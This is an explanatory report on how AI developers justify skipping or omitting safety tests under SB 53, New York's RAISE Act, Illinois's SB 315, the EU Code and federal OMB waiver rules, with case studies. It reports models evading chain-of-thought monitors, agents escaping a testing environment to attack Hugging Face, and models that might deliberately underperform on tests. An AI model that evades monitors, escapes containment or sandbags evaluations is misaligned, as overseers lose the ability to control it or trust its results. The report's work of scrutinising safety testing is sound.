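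Nothing in that list requires the developer to name a test it skipped or explain why. The developer can satisfy the item on third-party evaluators by stating that none were involved, whereas a signatory of the EU Code would have to justify their absence. A reader can find an omission only by checking each test promised in the framework against the system card.

If the developer that gave Model B a multiple-choice quiz has a framework that calls for an expert biology exercise before every release, it has broken the framework and therefore the law, however good its reasons. If the framework calls for "appropriate biological evaluations", the quiz may well comply, and the developer need not explain anything. SB 53 thus makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, so we should expect company lawyers to prefer vague ones. But developers that have signed the EU Code have to write fairly detailed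 frameworks anyway, and a developer may want to show customers that it tests its models seriously.

SB 53 also prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. If the system card claims that Model B went through every test the framework requires, the developer may have broken the law both by skipping the exercise and by claiming to have done it. The statute excuses a false statement that was made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so an honest misreading of the framework would not excuse skipping the exercise.

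### Reasons for changes and redactions

SB 53 does require written reasons in two related situations. The first is when a developer materially modifies its framework, which it must review at least once a year. The developer must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days of the change.

No official has to accept the justification, and the statute does not specify what a good one would contain or require advance notice. The developer of Model B could delete the expert exercise from its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. In the meantime, anyone comparing the system card with the published framework would see a breach, but the developer could reply that the rule had already changed. It is unclear whether a court would accept this, since the law also requires the developer to publish the framework it applies.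 The EU Code makes such a last-minute change harder, because a signatory must finalize its framework at least two weeks before the release.

The justification can still be useful, because the developer has to defend a general rule. Biologists and rival companies can criticize a policy such as "We no longer run the exercise on any model below a certain score," and the developer will have to follow it for later models too. Few outsiders can check a claim about a single product, such as "Model B was too weak to need the exercise."

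A developer must also give reasons for redactions. It may redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Redacting the tasks in a biology exercise is clearly sensible, because they could help an attacker. There is less justification for hiding the fact that the exercise did not take place, since this would tell an attacker very little. A reader should therefore check whether a redaction removes the content of a test or hides whether the test took place.

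### Who enforces it

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under these provisions. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and a developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework. The maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just large enough for these duties to apply, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The provisions give no official the power to block the release of a model whose developer has skipped a test.

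California's statute does not assign anyone to read the transparency reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review reports of critical safety incidents, and it receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, normally every three months, but it has no duty to compare a system card with a framework. In practice, journalists, researchers and advocacy groups do this work, and critics have already alleged breaches.

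The developer's own staff could be a better source. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report their employer to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. The employer may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These employees are likely to know that a quiz replaced the expert exercise, and they may know whether the launch date was the real reason.

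### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). The amendments brought the act closer to SB 53. They replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The higher maximum for repeat violations still differs from California's law, and it matters most for a developer that skips the same test in release after release.

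*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the other difference, a new state office with the power to make rules. If that power extends to the content of frameworks, the office could require developers to state in them which tests they will run and when they may skip one. Such a rule would address vague promises without a new statute.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. From 1 January 2028, large developers must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, which no other state requires, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. The duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028, and the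 state's emergency management agency and attorney general oversee the law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Like New York, Illinois sets a separate penalty for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Audits will make someone responsible for comparing what a developer promised with what it did, which is nobody's job now. An auditor with access to internal records should easily discover that Model B never had its expert exercise. But an annual audit is a later review, so Model B could be on sale for many months before the auditor reaches it. An audit of compliance also does little about a weak framework. If the framework promised only a quiz, the developer can pass the audit by giving the quiz.

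### When a framework calls for a full test

Because the state laws refer back to the framework, its most important sentences are often those that define when a full round of testing is due. SB 53 requires developers to publish their criteria for deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report, but developers choose those criteria themselves.

If Model B is a distilled copy of Model A and performs about as well as its developer predicted, a developer with OpenAI's rule could skip the biology exercise without this counting as an omission, because there was no unexpected increase in capability. Read literally, the rule also would not apply to a large increase that the developer had predicted, though such an increase might matter just as much for safety.

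Google DeepMind's rule avoids the problem with expectations, but developers and regulators could still dispute whether new capabilities are "meaningful" or performance is "materially" better. An attorney general trying to show that a developer had broken such a rule would need an expert to testify that a particular improvement was material, and the developer could easily find another expert to disagree.

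Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now replaced, used numerical thresholds, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute. Suppose a developer with this rule releases a model with three times the effective compute of the last one it fully assessed, and two months later releases another with three times the effective compute of the first. Each increase is less than fourfold, but the second model has nine times the effective compute of the last fully assessed one, so it requires a full assessment. Counting from the last full assessment prevents a developer from avoiding the test through a series of small increases. The EU Code's comparisons do not clearly prevent this.

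Numerical thresholds are easier to enforce, but they measure computing power rather than dangerous abilities. A model can gain a dangerous ability from a little specialized training data, with hardly any increase in computing power, and a much larger model may be no more capable in biology. A sensible framework would probably always require the full test above a numerical threshold, and use a looser criterion that can require it sooner.

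### When a rival releases a risky model

Some frameworks also let a developer relax its rules in response to a competitor's release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer has released a model that has high or critical dangerous capabilities but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework contained a similar clause.

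The argument for such clauses is that if attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on one more model protect few people and mostly drive customers away from the careful company. The worry is that every developer can cite a rival to justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI's conditions partly address this, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

OpenAI's clause concerns safeguards, so it does not excuse a missing test. If anything, it makes testing more important, since the company can hardly judge what its model adds to the overall risk without measuring the model's abilities. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a broader clause, under which the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Those protocols include the evaluations, so the company could have cited the clause to defend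 omitting one.

These clauses may also weaken the duty to explain under SB 53. The law requires a developer to publish a justification when it modifies its framework, for example by deleting a safeguard. But a developer that uses a rival clause already in the framework can argue that it has modified nothing, and whether the public gets an explanation then depends on the clause. OpenAI's requires a public acknowledgement, but another company's might not.

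### Waivers in federal agencies

The US government has a formal procedure for waiving tests of AI systems that the government itself uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how agencies are run, set out the procedure in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum binds agencies and places no duties on model developers. It does not cover national security systems, and its testing rules do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

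The rules concern "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, such as access to jobs, credit or government services. Before such a use begins, the agency must test the AI in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. It must also complete an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. Other required practices include monitoring, training for operators and a way for people to appeal.

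An agency that buys a model from a vendor may have no access to the model's code or data. Under the memorandum, the agency must still test the model by another method, such as sending it questions and observing the answers, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results.

The agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these practices for a particular system if following the practice would, on balance, put people's safety or rights at greater risk, or if it would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must coordinate with other relevant officials and determine this in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context. The officer cannot delegate the decision to anyone more junior.

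Suppose an agency's flood-warning software fails a week before a hurricane, and an AI replacement would need two months of testing. The chief AI officer could reasonably find that waiting would put more people at risk than using the untested system, if the agency has no safer substitute and the replacement is not so bad that its warnings would mislead people. An agency that only wanted to announce a new chatbot on schedule would struggle to meet either ground, but the second is looser because the memorandum does not define a critical operation.

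After granting a waiver, the officer must certify every year that it is still valid and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. The officer may revoke it at any time. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must report its scope, justification and evidence to OMB. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification by 3 April 2026. Even if an agency keeps a use of AI secret, it must publish how many uses have a waiver and how many requirements it has waived for each.

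The waiver procedure requires much more than SB 53 requires of a developer, but OMB does not have to approve the waiver. The chief AI officer who grants it works for the agency that wants to use the system, and the memorandum also gives that officer the job of promoting AI adoption. Officers can renew a waiver any number of times. The procedure mainly adds a named senior official who has given a reason in writing and can be asked about it later.

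### How often agencies use waivers

Agencies seem to have granted very few waivers. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, contacted 28 agencies after the April deadline. It reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories and that the Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use. That waiver exempts a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review but not from testing. The department classifies the tool as not high-impact, so it presumably didn't need a waiver.

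Extensions were far more common under the earlier policy. In the 2024 inventory, agencies identified 227 uses that affected rights or safety, and 206 of them received up to an extra year to comply, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. Independent evaluations and impact assessments were among the requirements agencies most often wanted to postpone. M-25-21 replaced that policy in April 2025 and gave all agencies 365 days to put the required practices in place.

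The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses of AI, about twice as many as the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of the same inventory, counts 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported that pre-deployment testing was complete for 45 of these and in progress for 82. They gave no answer for the other 318, so the shortage of waivers does not show that agencies are running all the tests.

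OMB required an answer only for fully deployed uses, and some of the 445 were still pilots or in development, so the 318 blanks do not show that nobody ran a test. If any of the 82 systems with tests in progress were already in use, their agencies had deployed them first and were testing them afterwards, which is what a waiver is supposed to authorize.

Other agencies missed requirements without claiming a waiver. FedScoop found that NASA had not completed the independent review of its one high-impact use, although a spokesperson said the proper guardrails were in place. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements either. FedScoop (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security did not post its updated inventory until July. The memorandum requires an agency to stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, but agencies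 evidently do not always stop using a system when its entry is late or incomplete.

An agency can also avoid the tests by deciding that a use is not high-impact. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, and an official who disagrees must send the chief AI officer written documentation. The agency must publish a summary, but OMB sees the documentation only on request. AI Analytics counts 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. The Department of Energy made a similar change for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which freed them from the risk management rules. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

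Some of these decisions are surely correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails does not decide anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system removes every requirement at once, and the agency does not have to recertify the decision each year. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and an annual renewal, so an official with a deadline will usually prefer to argue that the rule does not apply. A pilot of limited scale and duration is also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply the required practices where practicable.

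## What reasons have developers given?

Like federal officials, AI companies have mostly argued that the rule does not cover their system. When a result is missing from a system card, the developer may not have run the test, may have run it without publishing the result, or may have run a similar test under a different framework. Skipping the test is the most serious for safety, but outsiders can seldom tell whether a test was skipped or its result was not published. In the main public disputes since 2025, the companies generally said they had tested their models, and critics could rarely prove otherwise.

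### Late and missing reports in 2025

In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, noted that OpenAI rated the underlying model, o3, as "medium" risk and promised to publish a system card later. The card came out about three weeks after the launch, and until then customers had the rating without the evidence for it. OpenAI almost certainly ran some tests to reach that rating, so this looks like late publication.

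Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's name for a system card), although it had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on its significant new models. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", a way to get feedback before the full launch, and that Google had already tested the model's safety. But within days Google opened the model to all users of its Gemini app, so "experimental" did not mean that access was limited to a small group.

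A short model card followed on 16 April, and critics called it thin. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and Google replied that it had kept them. Both sets of commitments were voluntary, so no regulator had to decide who was right. It is also unclear how much outsiders tested the version released in March. The Future of Life Institute lists access to "Preview 05-06", whose name suggests it dates from six weeks after the March release, as the highest level Google gave outside evaluators.

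OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025. It told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because the model was "not a frontier model". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noted that system cards were voluntary but were the industry's main way of describing its safety tests. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that the model's better performance made a report more important. OpenAI had made the same White House commitments as Google, which applied to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. The commitments gave GPT-4 as an example of those best models. GPT-4.1 was clearly more capable than GPT-4, so OpenAI's reason is valid only if the standard for "frontier" rises with every new release.

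When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a fuller explanation. He said the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3. This was a better reason, since readers could by then consult o3's system card. But OpenAI had published that card two days after first releasing GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company could have checked the comparison on the day of that first release.

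xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a system card. It had signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft safety framework, but had missed its own deadline for finishing the framework. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the release, and one of them called it reckless. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

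xAI later told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had also tested Grok 4, and that they had finished before xAI deployed the model widely even inside the company. It did not name them. If this is accurate, xAI ran its tests early and published late, which is much less worrying than not testing. However, the public had no way to know this in July, and still depends largely on xAI's word about the outside tests.

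### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous sentence

By early 2026, SB 53 legally required large developers to follow their own frameworks. The first public dispute under the law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised in that framework to use safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

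OpenAI's defence against the complaint about safeguards depended on its testing. The company argued that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was still developing better evaluations.

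The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not establish that the new one lacked autonomy. OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed its plan.

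Even if OpenAI's reading of the sentence is right, its evidence seems weak. A proxy test can more easily show that a model is autonomous than that it isn't, especially when the developer concedes that the proxy is its only evidence. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, reports that the company has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it could not rule this out. On that principle, OpenAI should have assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous and added the safeguards.

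SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification for a material change to their framework, but not for a clarification. OpenAI published its clarification of the sentence in a document released with the model, when its interpretation already favoured the release. The clarification would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published it a few months earlier.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. As far as is known, it has not announced a finding on the allegation.

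### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project made the broader accusation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explain that the claim rests on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The framework sets out four categories of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and "risk tiers" from one to three for judging how dangerous a model is. But OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September.

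OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation of our approach" and that the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. The company had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but under the older framework rather than the newer one at issue. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level.

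OpenAI weakens this reply by naming the newer document as its framework under California's law. It also says that the two frameworks "together" describe its practices, which helps its case somewhat. But a reader checking whether OpenAI kept its legal promises has to start with the newer document, and how much is missing depends on the category.

For cyber offence, OpenAI defines tier three in almost the same words as "critical" in the Preparedness Framework, so readers can infer Astra's tier and lose very little information.

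OpenAI could not easily have assigned a tier for manipulation, because the framework does not define any. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and believes that it can deal with many manipulation risks better by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. This gives a reason in advance for omitting a test. The reason is plausible for election campaigns run by many accounts, which may be visible only once the model is in use, but less so for a model's persuasiveness in a single conversation, which researchers can measure in an experiment.

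Loss of control is the most important gap. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it, so OpenAI cannot refer readers to the older document for one. The new framework describes three tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern AI systems that improve themselves. A tier-two model has roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks. It can also reliably avoid detection, including by systems that monitor its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering.

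OpenAI published results on this question under a different heading in its system card for Astra. It reported that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers had instructed them to. OpenAI thought the problem might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

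These findings do not settle whether Astra belongs in tier two. Someone could argue that it does not, because it does not evade monitors "reliably", or that it does, because an ability shown under instruction is still an ability. To assign a tier, OpenAI would have had to choose between these positions and defend its choice. At least for monitoring, then, OpenAI omitted a conclusion rather than a test.

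It is harder to say whether the omission is also illegal. OpenAI writes that it uses the tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and a lawyer could argue that this phrase permits the omission. But OpenAI also writes, without this qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It promises to publish "details" of its assessments when it launches a model, though not specifically the tiers. OpenAI may therefore have kept its promise if it reviewed the tiers internally, even though it published less than readers expected, but it departed from its framework if it never reviewed them.

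California could reduce such disputes by deciding how precise a framework has to be, since a verifier can check very little in a promise to use tiers "where practicable." *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the required level of detail among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

### California sues over how OpenAI tested

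California Attorney General Rob Bonta did act against OpenAI that autumn, but over a different matter. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), said his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

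California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it did not follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that its public assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, so a victory for the state would not necessarily settle whether OpenAI should have published risk tiers.

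OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. Bonta's claims are allegations rather than court findings, and he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky.

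The suit concerns harm done by testing. In the complaint, the California Attorney General criticizes OpenAI for deliberately omitting or removing safeguards while experimenting with its models. But a developer has to test a model with the safeguards off to learn the worst it can do. The sensible response is to contain the test better. A cautious legal department might instead cite the lawsuit as a reason to postpone cyber tests altogether. If so, it should have to show what containment it considered and why that would not have been enough.

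The case also suggests how hard it is to check a company's account afterwards. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If his complaint is accurate, Bonta had not obtained a full list of incidents after a month and a half, even with subpoena power.

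### What would make each reason good

Companies have relied on a small number of reasons, and each could be a good one if the developer supplied the right evidence.

**The model is not a new frontier model.** OpenAI said this about GPT-4.1. To support this claim, a developer needs a definition of "frontier" that it published before it had the model to release. It also needs results showing that the model is weaker than a tested model at dangerous tasks, because general intelligence only roughly predicts performance on them. In California, SB 53 now defines the term, so a company that gave OpenAI's reason today would have to show from its training records that its model fell below the law's threshold or was not new.

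**The release is only a preview.** Google gave this reason for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would be a good reason if the developer had limited the number of users, could withdraw the model quickly, and had set a date by which it would either publish the report or end the preview. A preview for 200 vetted customers is a reasonable way to learn about a model. When anyone with the app can use the model, calling it a preview warns users that it may change, but doesn't indicate how much harm it could do in the meantime. If Google had already completed its safety tests, as Doshi said, calling the model experimental explained only why Google had not written up the results.

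**The model is close to an earlier one.** Heidecke partly relied on this reason when comparing GPT-4.1 with o3. A developer who gives it needs to show that the models have both similar abilities and similar safeguards, since one does not guarantee the other. Bowen and colleagues tested this with a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 percent correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon, GPT-4o complied with about half of them, and o1 with fewer than 15 percent.

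The paper presents this as a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation, and a knowledge quiz does not measure whether someone could make a weapon. Still, the result is enough to show that matching Model A's quiz scores is not a good reason to skip Model B's safeguard tests, because the quiz does not test safeguards.

OpenAI said roughly that another framework covered the missing tiers. The company could support this claim with a one-page table matching each promised assessment to the test it ran, the result and the conclusion. The table would be easy to make if the tests existed. For Astra, the cyber row would be simple to complete, but the loss-of-control row would have monitoring results and no conclusion, so readers would see where the older framework failed to cover the newer one.

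**There was no time, no evaluator or no adequate test.** No developer in these disputes publicly said it had looked for outside evaluators and found none, though such a claim could appear in reports that only the AI Office sees. That would be a good reason if the developer could show whom it approached, when, and on what terms. Lack of time is a good reason only when something outside the developer's control, such as an attack in progress, set the deadline.

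OpenAI has argued more often that an adequate test does not exist. It said this about long-range autonomy, and it writes in the Frontier Governance Framework that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The nuclear claim is convincing, since a private company cannot readily obtain the secret information it would need to judge a model's answers. But a government laboratory could obtain it, and OpenAI says it will work with national security bodies on how to assess the risk. Reviewers should therefore ask whether such a body has tested the model, even if the results stay secret. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI could at least publish how well its proxy measures had predicted the behaviour of earlier models.

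The same framework also gives a reason based on timing, which reviewers might overlook. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This seems fair, since the new model will need its own report. But plans can change, so a reason that depends on a future release should expire if the release does not happen.

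### How many companies have outside tests

Individual disputes mostly concern a few well-known companies, because these publish enough for critics to find the gaps. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a wider comparison, covering one leading model from each of eight developers. It used the companies' published documents and survey answers to compare their disclosures with the EU Code's requirements, including the one on independent external evaluators. In a separate comparison, it recorded whether each company described how it drew out a model's abilities, such as by giving the model tools or many attempts.

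| Company and model | Outside safety tests | Evaluators named | Longest continuous access | Methods of drawing out abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reported | Yes | Not given | Reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Reported | Yes | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | Reported |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reported | No | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 | Reported |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Survey answer only | No | Over 5 weeks | Not mentioned |
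| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Survey answer only | Yes | Not given | Not mentioned |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned | – | – | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned | – | – | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | – | – | Not mentioned |

Five of the eight companies reported some outside testing, but only three did so in public documents, and only Anthropic and OpenAI named the testers there. The Institute lists Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba as "Not mentioned" because it found no report of outside tests, though they may have had some. Most of these companies have since replaced the models that the figures describe.

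Outside testing also varies between companies. OpenAI listed nine organizations for GPT-5, including METR, AISI and the American government's testing centre. Some evaluators could use a version without the usual refusals or filters. But the longest period of access was at most three weeks, shorter than the 20 business days that the Code's drafters considered appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI also had the final say on which of the evaluators' findings went into its system card, and the tests finished only after it had deployed the model widely inside the company. If the main worry is loss of control, this timing matters because a model could cause harm before it is released to customers.

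Google's outside testers chose their own methods, but the company's staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. Z.ai named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a government ministry, as an outside tester. xAI reported the longest access of any company in the table but did not name the testers, so nobody can ask them what they found. If a regulator only required companies to state whether outsiders had tested a model, all of these companies would answer "yes" despite these differences.

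In a narrower survey, Bowen and colleagues reviewed seven systems in 2025. Only o1 came with published results for dangerous abilities both before and after its developer added safeguards. Anthropic reported only the results from before safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google reported only the results from after safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta said it had not detected a meaningful benefit to malicious users from Llama 3.1, but gave no results to support this.

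*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores what companies promise in 12 safety frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company with a low score may still run many tests that it never promised.

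## How can a reviewer tell a good reason from a weak one?

A reviewer who can question the developer and see its records can judge its reasons better than the critics of OpenAI and Google could, since they usually had only a spokesperson's sentence or two to work with. The reviewer has to decide whether the developer already knows enough to release the model without the missing test. The reviewer doesn't have to determine whether the model is dangerous, which may be impossible without that test. Six steps cover most cases.

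1. Name the missing test and the question it would have answered.
2. State the developer's claim in one sentence.
3. List the assumptions that must be true for the claim to hold.
4. Check the evidence for each assumption.
5. Look for facts that would defeat the claim even if all the evidence is accurate.
6. Accept the reason, refuse it, or accept it with conditions and an end date.

Naming the question the skipped test was meant to answer helps prevent the developer from answering an easier one. An expert biology exercise measures how much a model can help trained people plan an attack. If the developer replies that Model B refuses harmful requests, it has described the model's willingness to help rather than its ability. Reducing the claim to one sentence similarly keeps the developer to a single argument. "Model B is less capable than Model A", "Model B is as well protected" and "we could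 find nobody to test it" each need different evidence, and a justification that shifts between them may prove none.

Reviewers need to look for facts that would defeat a developer's reason, because a developer can report everything accurately and still be wrong. Suppose Model B has lower scores than Model A and the same safeguards, but the developer plans to publish Model B's parameters. Anyone could then retrain Model B to remove the safeguards, so the comparison with Model A would no longer support the release.

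### What the developer has to assume

*Declare and Justify* identifies three assumptions behind the conclusion that a tested model lacks a dangerous ability. The testers must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. Their tasks must be a good substitute for the dangerous activity, so that a model that fails them could not carry out the activity in some other way. And the testers must have drawn out everything the model can do.

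A developer that skips a test and relies on Model A's results instead still needs all three assumptions to hold for Model A's test, and must also assume that the results carry over to Model B. It is in effect making a forecast about a model it has not tested. The paper separately lists seven assumptions behind forecasts about future models, and several of them also apply to a sibling model. One is that the forecaster has tracked everything that affects ability, including computing power, data quality, architecture and training methods. Another is that its forecasts are accurate, which a developer could support by showing how well it predicted the abilities of earlier models.

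*Declare and Justify* also questions whether dangerous abilities always come after simpler ones that a test can detect. A developer that uses a general biology quiz to rule out help with weapons assumes that no model could give such help without doing well on the quiz. This is plausible, but the paper argues that nobody can yet rigorously establish which abilities must come first. It also doubts that the gap between the warning sign and the danger will always be long enough. This matters for end dates, because a developer that skips the exercise for four releases in a row needs a longer gap than one that skips it once.

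The assumptions are easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. To assess misuse, testers only have to match what an attacker could achieve, and they can give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. A model acting on its own might find methods that no human would think of, or deliberately do badly on the test. A reviewer should therefore accept fewer reasons for a missing loss-of-control test than for a missing test for biological misuse.

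The paper proposes that developers publish and justify their assumptions, that outside experts review the justifications, and that developers stop development if the justifications are inadequate. This would be very strict as a general rule, since the paper concludes that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified. It is more moderate when applied to a single skipped test, because a developer that cannot justify its forecast can usually run the test instead. The developer would then no longer need the forecast, though the test would still depend on the three assumptions about testing.

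### Arranging the reasons as a safety case

Other industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, have a standard form for this kind of argument, called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Safety cases emerged after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question an older approach, in which a company showed that its design followed specific rules. Critics thought the rules did not encourage companies to assess the safety of the whole system.

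A safety case has four parts: scope, objective, argument and evidence. For Model B, the scope might be that customers use the model through the developer's app, without tools. The objective might be that Model B adds no material biological risk beyond Model A's. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to show that the objective is met, and the evidence includes the test results, the methods and the names of any experts consulted. The reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them, so a test the developer wants to skip remains necessary until the developer has shown otherwise.

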